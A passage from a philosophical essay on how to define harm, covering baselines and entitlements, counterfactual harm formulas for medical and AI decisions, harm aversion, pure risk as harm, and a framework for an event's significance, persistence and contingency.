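The opposite problem arises when someone has learned to expect nothing good. Theories of coercion face the same choice of baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* notes that when a robber demands a passerby's money, the baseline could reflect that she expects to keep it, wants to keep it or has a right to keep it. These usually coincide, but a person whom others regularly mistreat expects worse treatment than she wants or has a right to.

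Robert Nozick imagined a man who regularly beats his slave and now says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave does some task today. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody may beat or enslave him. Suppose the slave's utility is 0 for a day with a beating, 0.4 for a day of slavery without one, and 1 for a day of freedom.

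| Default | Does the owner harm him by beating him? | Does the owner harm him by keeping him enslaved without a beating? |
|---|---|---|
| What he predicts: a beating (0) | No | No |
| Slavery without the beating (0.4) | Yes | No |
| What he is entitled to: freedom (1) | Yes | Yes |

Measuring harm only against what is predicted to happen gives the worst results for the people others treat worst. A slave owner could make a beating count as harmless by beating the slave so regularly that the slave came to expect it.

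Nozick chose between the two baselines by asking which course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick meant this rule for threats and offers, and it works poorly for harm. The burglar prefers the course of events he predicted, in which the door is unlocked, so the rule would again imply that the owner harmed him by locking it.

Breaking a promise that nobody believed is a less clear case of harm. Suppose Batman promises Robin new clubs every spring and never buys them. This spring he promises again. Everyone, including Robin, assumes he won't keep his word, and he doesn't. The predictive default is 0, so by that standard Batman hasn't harmed Robin. But if the promise entitles Robin to the clubs, the default is 1 and Batman has harmed him.

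Even Robin's entitlement to the clubs is open to dispute. T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind because of the expectations they create. On that view, Batman's promise may not bind him, because nobody believed it and so nobody expected him to keep it. Other philosophers could say that Batman owes Robin the clubs because he gave his word, whatever Robin believed. Batman would then have wronged Robin, but whether he also harmed him would be a separate question.

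Belief matters more when someone acts on it. If Robin had trusted Batman and given away his old clubs, he would now have none. He would be worse off than before the promise, and worse off than if Batman had said nothing, so we wouldn't need a default based on entitlement to see that the false promise harmed him.

### The moral minimum

If entitlements set the default, the definition of harm comes close to Immerman's moral minimum account, which compares an act with doing one's duty and no more. Knight could have done the moral minimum by nodding at Phil or wishing him a pleasant day. The account counts Knight's choking of Phil as a harm because it falls short of that minimum, but does not count his failure to give Phil a kidney as one, since donating would go beyond it.

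It isn't clear what the moral minimum would be for a branch that falls on Immerman's shoulder, because only agents have obligations. Immerman doesn't consider this limitation fatal, since ethics is mostly about actions.

His stronger objection is that the parent has a duty to harm the attacking dog. Someone can also break an obligation without doing harm. Suppose Immerman promises his spouse to do something nice for his in-laws and does slightly less than he promised. He has broken an obligation, but he has helped his in-laws rather than harmed them.

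Ordinary speech fits this distinction. A police officer accused of harming someone can deny the charge by saying "I didn't do anything to him." If the officer says "I was just doing what I was supposed to" instead, that sounds like an excuse for a harm the officer did do.

Another objection is circularity. Many people think an act can be wrong because it harms someone. But if we define harm as falling short of what morality requires, we need to know what is wrong before we can say what is harmful, so harm cannot explain wrongness. Immerman thinks this objection may not be decisive either, because people want an account of harm for various purposes, and not all of those purposes require harm to explain obligation.

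Circularity is easiest to avoid when the entitlement doesn't depend on the idea of harm. The clerk should hand over the clubs because the customer has paid for them, and we can establish that without deciding whether withholding them is a harm. Circularity is harder to avoid if the entitlement is simply a right not to suffer harm, because we would then need to define harm before we could set the default.

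Hanna warns against moralizing harm, which means calling an act harmful because we think it is wrong or badly motivated. A boulder injures someone just as much whether it falls by itself or somebody pushes it. Self-defence can harm an attacker even when it is justified.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a list of duties, so they can agree with Hanna about these cases. The default for the person under the boulder, the attacker and the dog can be the utility of being uninjured. They also consider a theft whose victim gets his money back from someone else and never notices. They conclude that the theft didn't harm him because he ends up no worse off than the default, though critics insist that stealing is harmful regardless.

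Morality is harder to keep out of the cases that the default utility was supposed to solve. An injury leaves Robin worse off than if he were healthy, but there is no similarly natural number of golf clubs he should have. To choose one, we have to appeal to a custom, a promise or a right, and the slave's case shows that custom can be unjust. So what people were entitled to expect seems most relevant to whether withholding a benefit is a harm, and much less relevant to whether breaking someone's arm is.

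### Who chooses the default?

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default, and they regard disagreement about it as a feature of their definition. For example, people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanizing him. Under this definition, they can be disagreeing about the right default even if they agree about what the doctor did and how the patient would otherwise have lived.

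They also describe a hospital that uses an AI system to look for brain tumours. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. His family says he would probably have lived if a person had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so one should compare his death only with outcomes possible under that policy. Both sides can use the definition to state their positions precisely, but it doesn't determine which one a court should accept.

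If anyone could choose any default, a defendant could avoid every charge of harm by setting the default utility at 0, the lowest possible utility. Beckers and colleagues make a similar objection to a rival account that compares acts with a default action, arguing that the notion of a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one. Their own definition does require people to justify their choice of default utility. They say that applying it in practice will take guidelines, which they leave for later work.

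Eggleston's objection to Norcross may apply here too. Two people who use different defaults can both be right when one says that the doctor harmed the patient and the other says that he didn't, and they may not realise that they aren't contradicting each other. Stating the default removes the confusion, but they still have to decide which default to use. A regulator who adopted the definition for autonomous cars would have to choose a default before judging a crash like Bob's, and also decide whether an alert counts as unavailable to a car that never alerts its driver.

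## How much harm does an action do when its outcome is a matter of chance?

Ruth is driving through the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If it lands heads, she will turn right, where she is very likely to find treasure. If it lands tails, she will turn left, where a cruel gang is very likely to enslave her. She dies suddenly before she reaches the junction. On the counterfactual comparative account, whether her death harmed her depends on how her life would have gone otherwise, but nothing settles how the coin would have landed.

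The example comes from Pitcovski and Peet's *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (2022). They value the rest of Ruth's life at 5 with the treasure and −5 with the gang, so her death lies somewhere between a harm of 5 and a benefit of 5. They find this acceptable in Ruth's case, but they worry about what follows from physics. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws of nature fix only the probabilities of where particles will go, so a released ball has a tiny chance of staying in the air. Likewise, if a woman who died at 20 had lived, there would have been a tiny chance of a quantum event damaging her brain and leaving her in agony for the rest of her life.

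On the standard theory of counterfactuals, her death definitely harmed her only if she is better off in all the closest worlds where she lives on. The world with the agony is as close as any other, because it has the same laws and the same past until her death. Suppose the ordinary ways her life could have continued are worth 2, 4 and 6, and the agony is worth −10. Her death could then be anything from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10. Almost every event has a freak alternative like this, so hardly any event would definitely harm anyone. Other interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but Pitcovski and Peet reply that a genocide in a world with chancy laws should still count as definitely harming its victims.

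Adam Wingårdh of LSE also thinks the problem is widespread. He argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he wouldn't have been. He considers this objection more decisive than those based on special cases.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to ignore freak worlds. We could treat one world as the closest as a brute fact, go by what happens in most of the closest worlds, or count worlds with freak events as further away. Pitcovski and Peet argue that all three go wrong when a freak event actually happens. In their example, Buster's life isn't worth living and looks set to stay that way. A passer-by saves him from a fatal fall, and a quantum event in a billionaire's brain then causes the billionaire to give him ten billion dollars. Suppose his life is now worth 200, while dying would have been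 worth 0 and a typical life after the rescue −100. The rescue benefited him by 200. But if he had died, we would have compared his death with a typical rescue and counted it as a benefit of 100. All three proposals therefore imply that he benefited from the rescue and would also have benefited from its absence. The example would work equally well with a lottery win in place of the quantum event.

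Averaging over the possible alternatives, weighted by their probabilities, removes the indeterminacy. If the agony has a probability of one in a billion and the other three futures are equally likely, the woman's death is a harm of almost exactly 4. But averaging doesn't help with Buster, because the average life after a rescue is still worth about −100. It also gives Ruth's death a harm of 0, which hides that she had a 50% chance each of losing a treasure and escaping slavery.

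### Comparing before averaging

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep those two possibilities apart by comparing each alternative with what happened before they take the average. They compare an action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the action led to outcome y in context x, its harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

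The sum runs over every outcome y\* the default action could have led to. P is the probability that the default action would have led to y\*, given what actually happened, and U is the affected party's utility. The context covers facts the action doesn't influence, such as a patient's medical history. The max means only alternatives better than the actual outcome count. The benefit b has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

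If we treat Ruth's survival as the default, her death has a harm of ½ × 5 = 2.5 from the treasure and a benefit of ½ × 5 = 2.5 from the gang.

To judge an action in advance, one averages its harm and benefit over the outcomes it might have. Richens and colleagues prove that

Expected benefit − expected harm = E[U | a] − E[U | ā]

where E[U | a] is the expected utility of the action. To see why, take any pair consisting of an outcome of the action and an outcome of the default, and let D be the first utility minus the second. The benefit is max(0, D) and the harm is max(0, −D), so benefit minus harm is always D. The average of D is just the average utility of the action minus the average utility of the default. How the outcomes pair up affects the harm and the benefit separately, but not the difference between them.

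Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm as such. They rank two actions equally if one does more harm than the other but also does more good by the same amount.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments that each raise the survival rate to 80 per cent. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

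In their causal model, three traits occur independently among patients. Half are robust and would survive untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
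| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 for both, because each treatment raises the chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

The formula also measures the harm to an individual patient. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but he may or may not have been robust, so the harm to him is 0.5. The harm to a patient who survives treatment 2 is 0, so the formula doesn't count exposure to the risk as a harm in itself.

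Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they cite no data. The preference seems reasonable when survival rates are equal.

### How much should harm count?

To make a decision-maker avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

Here λ is the degree of harm aversion. A decision-maker with a λ of 1 accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least two more units of expected benefit. For a doctor with this λ, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

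Harm aversion can also change decisions when survival rates differ. Suppose only 14 per cent of patients are allergic to treatment 2, so it saves 86 per cent. Half of those it kills would have survived untreated, and subtracting this harm gives a score of 0.86 − 0.07 = 0.79. The doctor still chooses treatment 1, so six more patients in every hundred die than would have died with treatment 2.

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) makes this objection to a related proposal by Judea Pearl and collaborators. A rule that treats patients whenever this raises their chance of recovery leads to as many recoveries as the available information allows. Any rule that decides differently leads to fewer, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call such a rule ethical. A patient who only wants to live would choose treatment 2, even if doctors are more responsible for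 deaths they cause than for deaths they fail to prevent. Harm aversion is easier to defend as a way to choose between treatments that save equally many patients than as a reason to choose one that saves fewer.

It does avoid one odd consequence of ordinary caution. Alice has invested 80 dollars, and her return follows a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 100 dollars. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the 80 dollars. The default is to leave the investment alone. Richens and colleagues compare three assistants:

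- The first maximises her expected return and multiplies the investment by 20. If she would have lost 100 dollars, she now loses 2,000.
- The second subtracts a penalty for variance, a standard measure of risk. It never makes the clever trade, however large or small the penalty, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. With a small penalty it multiplies the investment, and with a larger one it cancels.
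- The third subtracts a penalty for expected harm. If λ is below about 11.9, it multiplies by 20. Otherwise it makes the clever trade, which can't leave Alice worse off.

Cancelling removes all the risk, but the investment might have returned more than 80 dollars. The harm formula gives cancelling an expected harm of about 51 dollars and an expected benefit of about 31, and the difference is the 20-dollar fall in her expected return. The second assistant treats a market loss that would have happened anyway like a loss it causes.

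The third assistant isn't cautious in the everyday sense. Even with a λ of 10, it would multiply Alice's investment by 20, because this raises her expected return by 1,900 dollars and has an expected harm of only about 158.

### The drug-dose study

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to aripiprazole, a drug for psychosis. They used other researchers' published statistical model, fitted to the pooled results of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose will improve a patient's symptoms, with random terms for differences in response. They compared each dose with no dose and calculated the best dose for different values of λ.

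Without a penalty, the best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day. With a λ of 100, it fell to 17.3. Near the best dose, accepting 0.2 per cent less effect halved the expected harm, and accepting 2 per cent less cut it by 90 per cent.

These percentages make the harm sound larger than it is. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the best dose improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on average, and the expected harm is only about 0.005 points, which is why it takes such a large λ to change the dose noticeably. Harm here means only that the drug leaves a patient's symptoms worse than they would have been without it. The calculation leaves out side effects, which would matter in any real dosing decision.

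### What a trial can't show

In a hypothetical trial, 80 per cent of patients survive with treatment 2 and 50 per cent survive without it. Each patient is in only one group, so nobody can see whether those who died after treatment would have survived without it. These survival rates are consistent with treatment 2 killing 20 in every hundred patients treated, if all of those who died would otherwise have lived, or killing none, if they would all have died anyway.

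This is the identification problem. If a proportion p of patients survive with treatment and a proportion q survive without it, the proportion who die because of the treatment can be anything between

max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p)

For both treatments above, the range is 0 to 0.2, so a trial couldn't show that treatment 1 is less harmful. We know that it is less harmful only because, in the story, it has no effect on the patients it doesn't cure. In an example from Dawid and Senn, 49 per cent of treated patients and 21 per cent of untreated patients recover, and the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.21. The range shrinks to a single number only if everyone in one of the groups recovers or no one in it does.

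Richens and colleagues use the same fact to argue for their approach. Someone might try to discourage treatment 2 by giving a lower score to deaths that follow it. This works if the allergic patients are robust, but if none of them are, the lower score penalises a treatment that does no harm. Any score that depends only on actual outcomes must rank the treatments the same way in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any such score, the environment can change so that maximising the score leads to needlessly harmful actions. Retraining an AI system in the new environment doesn't help if it keeps the same score.

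If outcomes can't reveal harm, a harm-averse system needs a causal model whose assumptions go beyond the data. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest penalising the highest harm consistent with the data when the model is unknown. In their example, this gives both treatments a harm of 0.2 and removes the reason to prefer treatment 1.

More information about patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test identified the robust patients. A trial would show that they all survive untreated and that 80 per cent of them survive treatment 2. None of the others would survive untreated, so treatment 2 can't harm them. This fixes the expected harm at 0.1. But a doctor with this test would leave the robust patients untreated and give treatment 2 to everyone else, and 90 per cent would survive. This also maximises survival, so she would choose it even without a special aversion to harm.

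More fundamentally, Dawid and Senn doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under the treatment he doesn't receive, unless the present state of the universe determines its whole future. This is the problem of Ruth's coin again. The question doesn't arise in the causal model, because it represents chance as fixed traits such as robustness. But suppose an untreated patient's survival is like a coin toss that nobody has made. Then there is no fact about which patients who died after treatment 1 would have lived without it. If we assume the outcomes with and without treatment are independent, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments. So the claim that treatment 1 does no harm depends on what kind of chance is involved.

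### An allergic reaction to the standard medicine

Beckers and colleagues object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But the obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, which the doctor did. The action and the default are identical, so the calculated harm is 0. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by using a default utility, which needn't be the utility of any particular action.

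Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a basis for comparison, and that choosing an action as the default doesn't imply that it is harmless. Any action does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with itself. People who ask whether the medicine harmed the patient usually want to know how he would have done without it, so the default should be no treatment. Compared with no treatment, the medicine did harm him.

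The reply works, but it requires someone to choose a default for each question. Suppose a patient with the disease from the earlier example dies untreated. If a doctor should have given treatment 1, treatment 1 is the default, and the harm of withholding it is 0.6, since it cures 60 per cent of such patients. If a bystander with no duty of care did not treat the patient, the default is no treatment and the harm is 0.

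The choice also affects the comparison between the two treatments. Whichever treatment a hundred patients receive, 16 of them die who would have survived with the other, so the treatments are equally harmful compared with each other. Treatment 1 is less harmful only when each is compared with no treatment. Richens and colleagues consider this the right comparison for medicines because researchers usually measure a drug's harms against a placebo, but a patient whose doctor could have given either treatment might think the two should be compared with each other.

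Even with a suitable default, the formula has trouble with preemption. In one example, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing 2. In another, Alice shoots Bob because it is the only way to save him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, and the basic formula assigns no harm to either. Richens and colleagues think that Alice harms Bob in the first case but does not harm him, in the relevant sense, in the second. They therefore let the user exclude some causal paths, such as the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that, without a principle for choosing the paths, the user has too much freedom to get the desired answer.

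### Russian roulette and cash bail

Recent work asks whether harm-averse preferences are even coherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, respond to an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in which someone must play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 or a 1 in 7 chance of dying. Obviously the second is better. But suppose a decision-maker gives a score of 1 for choosing the first gamble when only the first would have let the player live, and half a point for choosing the second when only the second would have. If the gambles are independent, the scores are:

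- First gamble: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42
- Second gamble: ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42

The decision-maker therefore chooses the deadlier gamble. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that such preferences can lead to nonsensical advice and violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Without bail, 5/6 of such people would avoid rearrest before trial, and with bail 6/7 would. If each person's outcome with bail is independent of their outcome without it, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 per cent of people and causes one for about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to harm people by coercion could reasonably choose release.

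The cases probably differ because release is the default, what happens if the state leaves someone alone, while neither gamble is a default. The independence assumption also matters, because the same rearrest rates are consistent with bail causing no rearrests.

Koch and colleagues prove that the preferences satisfy the coherence axioms if we describe outcomes fully enough. A patient's death from a treatment must count as a different outcome from a death that would have happened anyway. If we record only whether the patient died, the preferences can look inconsistent.

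Sawant and Stensrud (2026) argue that these preferences can also go round in a circle. To see how, suppose three drugs give three equally common types of patient the following years of life:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drug B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Drug C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a doctor measures a drug's harm against whichever other drug is available, and counts a loss of two years as four times as bad as a loss of one. If she chooses A over B, two types of patient lose a year each, for a total harm of 2. If she chooses B over A, one type loses two years, for a harm of 4. So she prefers A to B, and by the same reasoning B to C and C to A. Koch and colleagues accept that preferences can be circular when the comparison depends on the available options. A fixed default, such as no treatment, prevents this because each drug then has a single score.

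Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed averaging over the chances of each outcome before scoring a decision. Koch and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility function, so causing a death no longer counts for more than failing to prevent one. Averaging Ruth's futures before comparing them with her death removed the separate harm and benefit in much the same way.

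Coherence doesn't solve the identification problem, which Koch and colleagues also attribute to Sarvet and Stensrud (2023). Koch and Imai showed in 2025 that trial data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single option. The harm penalty isn't additive, because whether a treatment harmed a patient depends on that patient's outcomes both with and without it. A doctor with coherent harm-averse preferences can therefore still not know, even after a very large trial, which treatment those preferences favour.

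## Can a change in the odds matter if nothing comes of it?

A factory starts releasing a chemical into the air of a town with 10,000 residents. The chemical raises each resident's lifetime risk of a certain cancer from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, so we should expect 110 cases instead of 100. Suppose that 110 residents fall ill, ten of them because of the chemical, and that those ten residents' tumours look like everyone else's.

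For each patient, the probability that the factory caused the illness is 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent. A court that asks whether the factory more likely than not caused a particular cancer would therefore dismiss all 110 claims, although ten of them are true. The total doesn't prove much either, because the number of cases in towns of this size without a factory would typically differ from 100 by about ten by chance.

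The factory harmed ten people if we judge ex post, by the outcome, because those ten would otherwise have stayed well. If we judge ex ante, by the probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, it slightly worsened the prospects of all 10,000 residents. If a cancer shortens life by ten years, each resident loses 0.01 years in expectation, or nearly four days. The total loss is 100 years either way, but the ex post method assigns it to ten people, while the ex ante method spreads it across all 10,000. The formula for counterfactual harm instead divides the same 100 years among the 110 patients.

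The dispute is mainly about the other 9,990 residents. The chemical never made them ill, and we can suppose that they never find out about it. Philosophers call this a pure risk. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) points out that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, so whether the risk itself harmed these residents has practical consequences.

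### Is risk itself a harm?

Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani have each argued that imposing a risk can be a harm even if nothing comes of it. All three use Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, but they disagree about which interest a risk sets back.

Finkelstein (2003) argues that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so exposing them to such risks thwarts a preference and lowers their welfare. This argument is weak where it assumes that the preference counts separately from the preference for staying healthy. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, compares someone who can reach an apple with someone who needs a ladder. The second person satisfies an extra desire, for the ladder, but her life doesn't go better for it, because she wanted the ladder only to get the apple. The residents similarly want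 to avoid the risk only because they don't want cancer, so by the same reasoning, thwarting that preference doesn't lower the welfare of the 9,990 who don't get cancer from the factory.

Bowen accepts that some people might want to avoid a risk for its own sake. But it seems odd that the factory would then harm the residents who have this desire and not their neighbours. Yan Kai Zhou defends the desire-based account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, though he describes it as widely unpopular.

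In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) appeals to autonomy, which requires having enough acceptable options. He compares imposing a risk with laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in the trap, walking safely along the path is no longer an option. Similarly, the factory takes away the option of living in the town without the extra risk.

This assumes that a risk is bad because it closes options. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's later book in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so none of her options has become more dangerous than the others. But she is clearly at risk. Simons also compares a gun that will kill you only if you sit still with a device that will kill you only if you move. The device closes far more options,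 but if you were planning to stay in your chair, the gun is the bigger threat.

Bowen adds that babies have no autonomy to lose, but exposing them to a risk of death plainly matters. Oberdiek concedes that some risks leave autonomy intact, such as the risk from a trap in a remote forest you never visit. An extra risk of one in a thousand may be another, since many people would accept it for a shorter commute.

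Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that someone who shoots at you and misses has set back your interest in dignity by making you a target. Her argument covers only people who intend harm, and the factory's owner presumably just wants to save money. Placani thinks reckless and negligent risks can also violate dignity, but she doesn't try to identify which ones do.

Even when someone intends harm, it isn't clear that the risk is what violates the victim's dignity. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Rowe describes Beth, who plays Russian roulette with a gun pointed at Adam, who is unaware of her. She thinks she has loaded a bullet, but it is a blank. Beth shows Adam the same contempt as she would with a real bullet, although he is never in danger of being shot.

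### The perfect predictor

Rowe uses the blank to argue that a risk that exists only in someone's mind can't interfere with anyone else's interests. For risks that don't depend on what anyone thinks, he imagines that Beth sets up a lottery machine with twenty balls, which will fire a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. Suppose someone who knows every relevant cause could predict with certainty that it won't draw 13. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the risk itself doesn't harm Adam. In the town, such a guardian would pay to protect ten residents but not the rest.

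Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that objective probability is the best judgement anyone could make given all the relevant facts. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability of drawing number 13 was zero all along, so Adam faced no risk and the example can't show that risks are harmless. Stefánsson thinks a real risk can set back someone's interest in safety without her knowing, just as a dangerously high temperature can make running unsafe for her.

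This answers Rowe's example, but if perfect predictions are always possible, every objective probability is 0 or 1 and there are no pure risks. Ten residents were then certain to get cancer from the factory and the others were certain not to, so the number harmed is ten again. To count all 10,000 as harmed, Stefánsson needs there to be limits on what even an ideal reasoner could know.

### Counting the same cancer twice

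Bowen has another objection, which applies no matter which interest a risk is supposed to set back. Suppose one person has a 50 per cent risk of electrocution and another has a 25 per cent risk, and both are electrocuted. If the electrocution is a harm of 100 and each risk is a further harm proportional to its probability, the first person suffers 150 and the second 125. But their injuries are identical, so it seems wrong that one of them suffered more harm.

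Finkelstein and Placani reply that when the outcome happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so both victims suffer 100. Bowen objects that the electrocution must then have made the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75, even though it was the same electrocution. It is also hard to see why the harm of a risk should remain only when the outcome doesn't happen.

Absorption doesn't correct the total for the town either. The ten victims lose ten years each, or 100 years in all. The other 9,990 residents each keep a risk-harm of 0.01 years, which adds 99.9 years. The factory would have done almost 200 years' worth of harm, about twice the expected amount. Someone could reply that risk-harm is too different from lost life to add to it, but they would then need another way to measure risk-harm.

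I think it's better to say that the factory may have wronged 10,000 people and harmed ten. Rowe and Bowen both accept that imposing a risk can be wrong without being a harm. But then we lose the convenient explanation that it is wrong because it harms people, and where the law compensates only harm, the other 9,990 have no claim. Some courts have moved a little in the other direction. According to an earlier Jotwell review of Oberdiek's article, the number of jurisdictions that compensate patients for the loss of a chance in medical malpractice cases has grown slowly but steadily.

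### Whose probability counts?

The extra risk of one in a thousand is an average across the town. Suppose 2,000 residents smoke and the chemical causes eight cancers among them, but only two among the 8,000 who don't. A non-smoker's extra risk is then 1 in 1,000 if she is counted among all residents, and 1 in 4,000 if she is counted among non-smokers. If probabilities are frequencies in a group, her risk depends on which group is used. This is called the reference class problem.

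Oberdiek's solution is to ask what risk a reasonable person would see in the evidence, and to describe it in the gravest way that applies to those at risk. For example, the risk to coal miners in West Virginia is the risk of working in a mine, which is higher than the average risk of living in coal country. But Simons asks whether we should then use the even higher risk faced by inattentive miners or by those who are already ill.

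Regulators need an answer because they often use frequencies to decide which risks to control. The lead opinion in the US Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision encouraged this by suggesting that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand risk of death significant. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulating by frequencies has no normative basis and should stop.

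Derek Parfit makes a related distinction between three senses of "wrong", which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* sets out:

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.
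- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our actual beliefs about the facts were true.

Suppose the owner decides not to install a filter that would be worth its price if it prevented ten cancers but not if it prevented none.

| Situation | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical causes ten cancers, but every study finds it harmless and the owner believes the studies | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
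| The chemical causes ten cancers and the studies show it, but the owner assumes it is harmless | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| The chemical is harmless, but the studies link it to ten cancers and the owner believes them | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In the last row, the owner harms nobody but is willing to let ten people get cancer to save money. A count of harms doesn't reflect that willingness. In the first row, he harms ten people, but nobody could reasonably blame him.

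The fact-relative sense is of little use to someone who has to decide. Parfit discusses a case in which floodwater is rising and 100 miners are all in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Blocking the shaft they are in saves them all, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither drowns ten. Blocking neither is certain to be wrong in the fact-relative sense, because blocking the miners' shaft would have saved everyone. Yet it is clearly the sensible choice, because blocking either shaft would kill 50 miners on average, compared with ten.

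The owner can't tell from his evidence which ten of the 10,000 residents the chemical would make ill, and all 10,000 have the same complaint against him. If he knew all the facts, he would know which ten, and the odds would no longer matter.

The Philosophers' Magazine considers using "wrong" in a single sense and saying what it is relative to, as in "wrong given only what he knew". It rejects this approach because a limited set of facts can't settle what is wrong. For instance, whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it under duress. But for the factory, it is probably enough to say which information we are using, whether or not "wrong" has several senses.

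### Significance, persistence and contingency

An event can also be significant without harming or wronging anyone. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) propose a way to estimate how much value an event adds to or removes from the world. They look at one feature of the world at a time, which could be anything from a headache to the existence of human civilisation.

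Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T how long the feature lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to them, compared with the status quo or another salient alternative. Then:

- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

The change in value, ΔV, is the product of significance, persistence and contingency. Contingency is 1 if the feature would not have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long the feature lasts.

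In their example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. Without the event, it would have been present only in the second and third, but the event makes it present in all four. The event therefore adds two periods and 1 + 8 = 9 in value. The feature's significance is 9/2, its persistence is 4 and its contingency is 2/4, and their product is 9.

Significance here depends partly on the status quo, which is a little odd, since we might expect only contingency to depend on it. MacAskill and colleagues therefore offer another version in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. In the example, significance becomes 15/4 and contingency 9/15, and the product is still 9.

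When the outcome is uncertain, they replace V and T with their expected values, EV and ET:

- Significance = ΔEV / ΔET
- Persistence = ET
- Contingency = ΔET / ET

The product is now the change in expected value. This isn't the same as averaging each factor across the possible outcomes and then multiplying the averages.

### A near miss

One night, a fault in the factory's storage tank threatens to release a cloud of gas that would kill everyone in the town. The gas will escape unless an engineer notices the fault, which she has a 90 per cent chance of doing. She notices and fixes it.

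Suppose the town would otherwise last another 200 years with 10,000 residents. If each year of a resident's life counts as one unit of value, the town's future is worth 2 million units.

| Event | Compared with | Duration (T or ET) | Change in duration | Contingency | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault, ex post | No fault | 200 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The fault, ex ante | No fault | 180 years | −20 years | −1/9 | −200,000 |
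| The repair, ex post | Nobody fixes the fault | 200 years | +200 years | 1 | +2,000,000 |
| The repair, ex post | A colleague fixes it instead | 200 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

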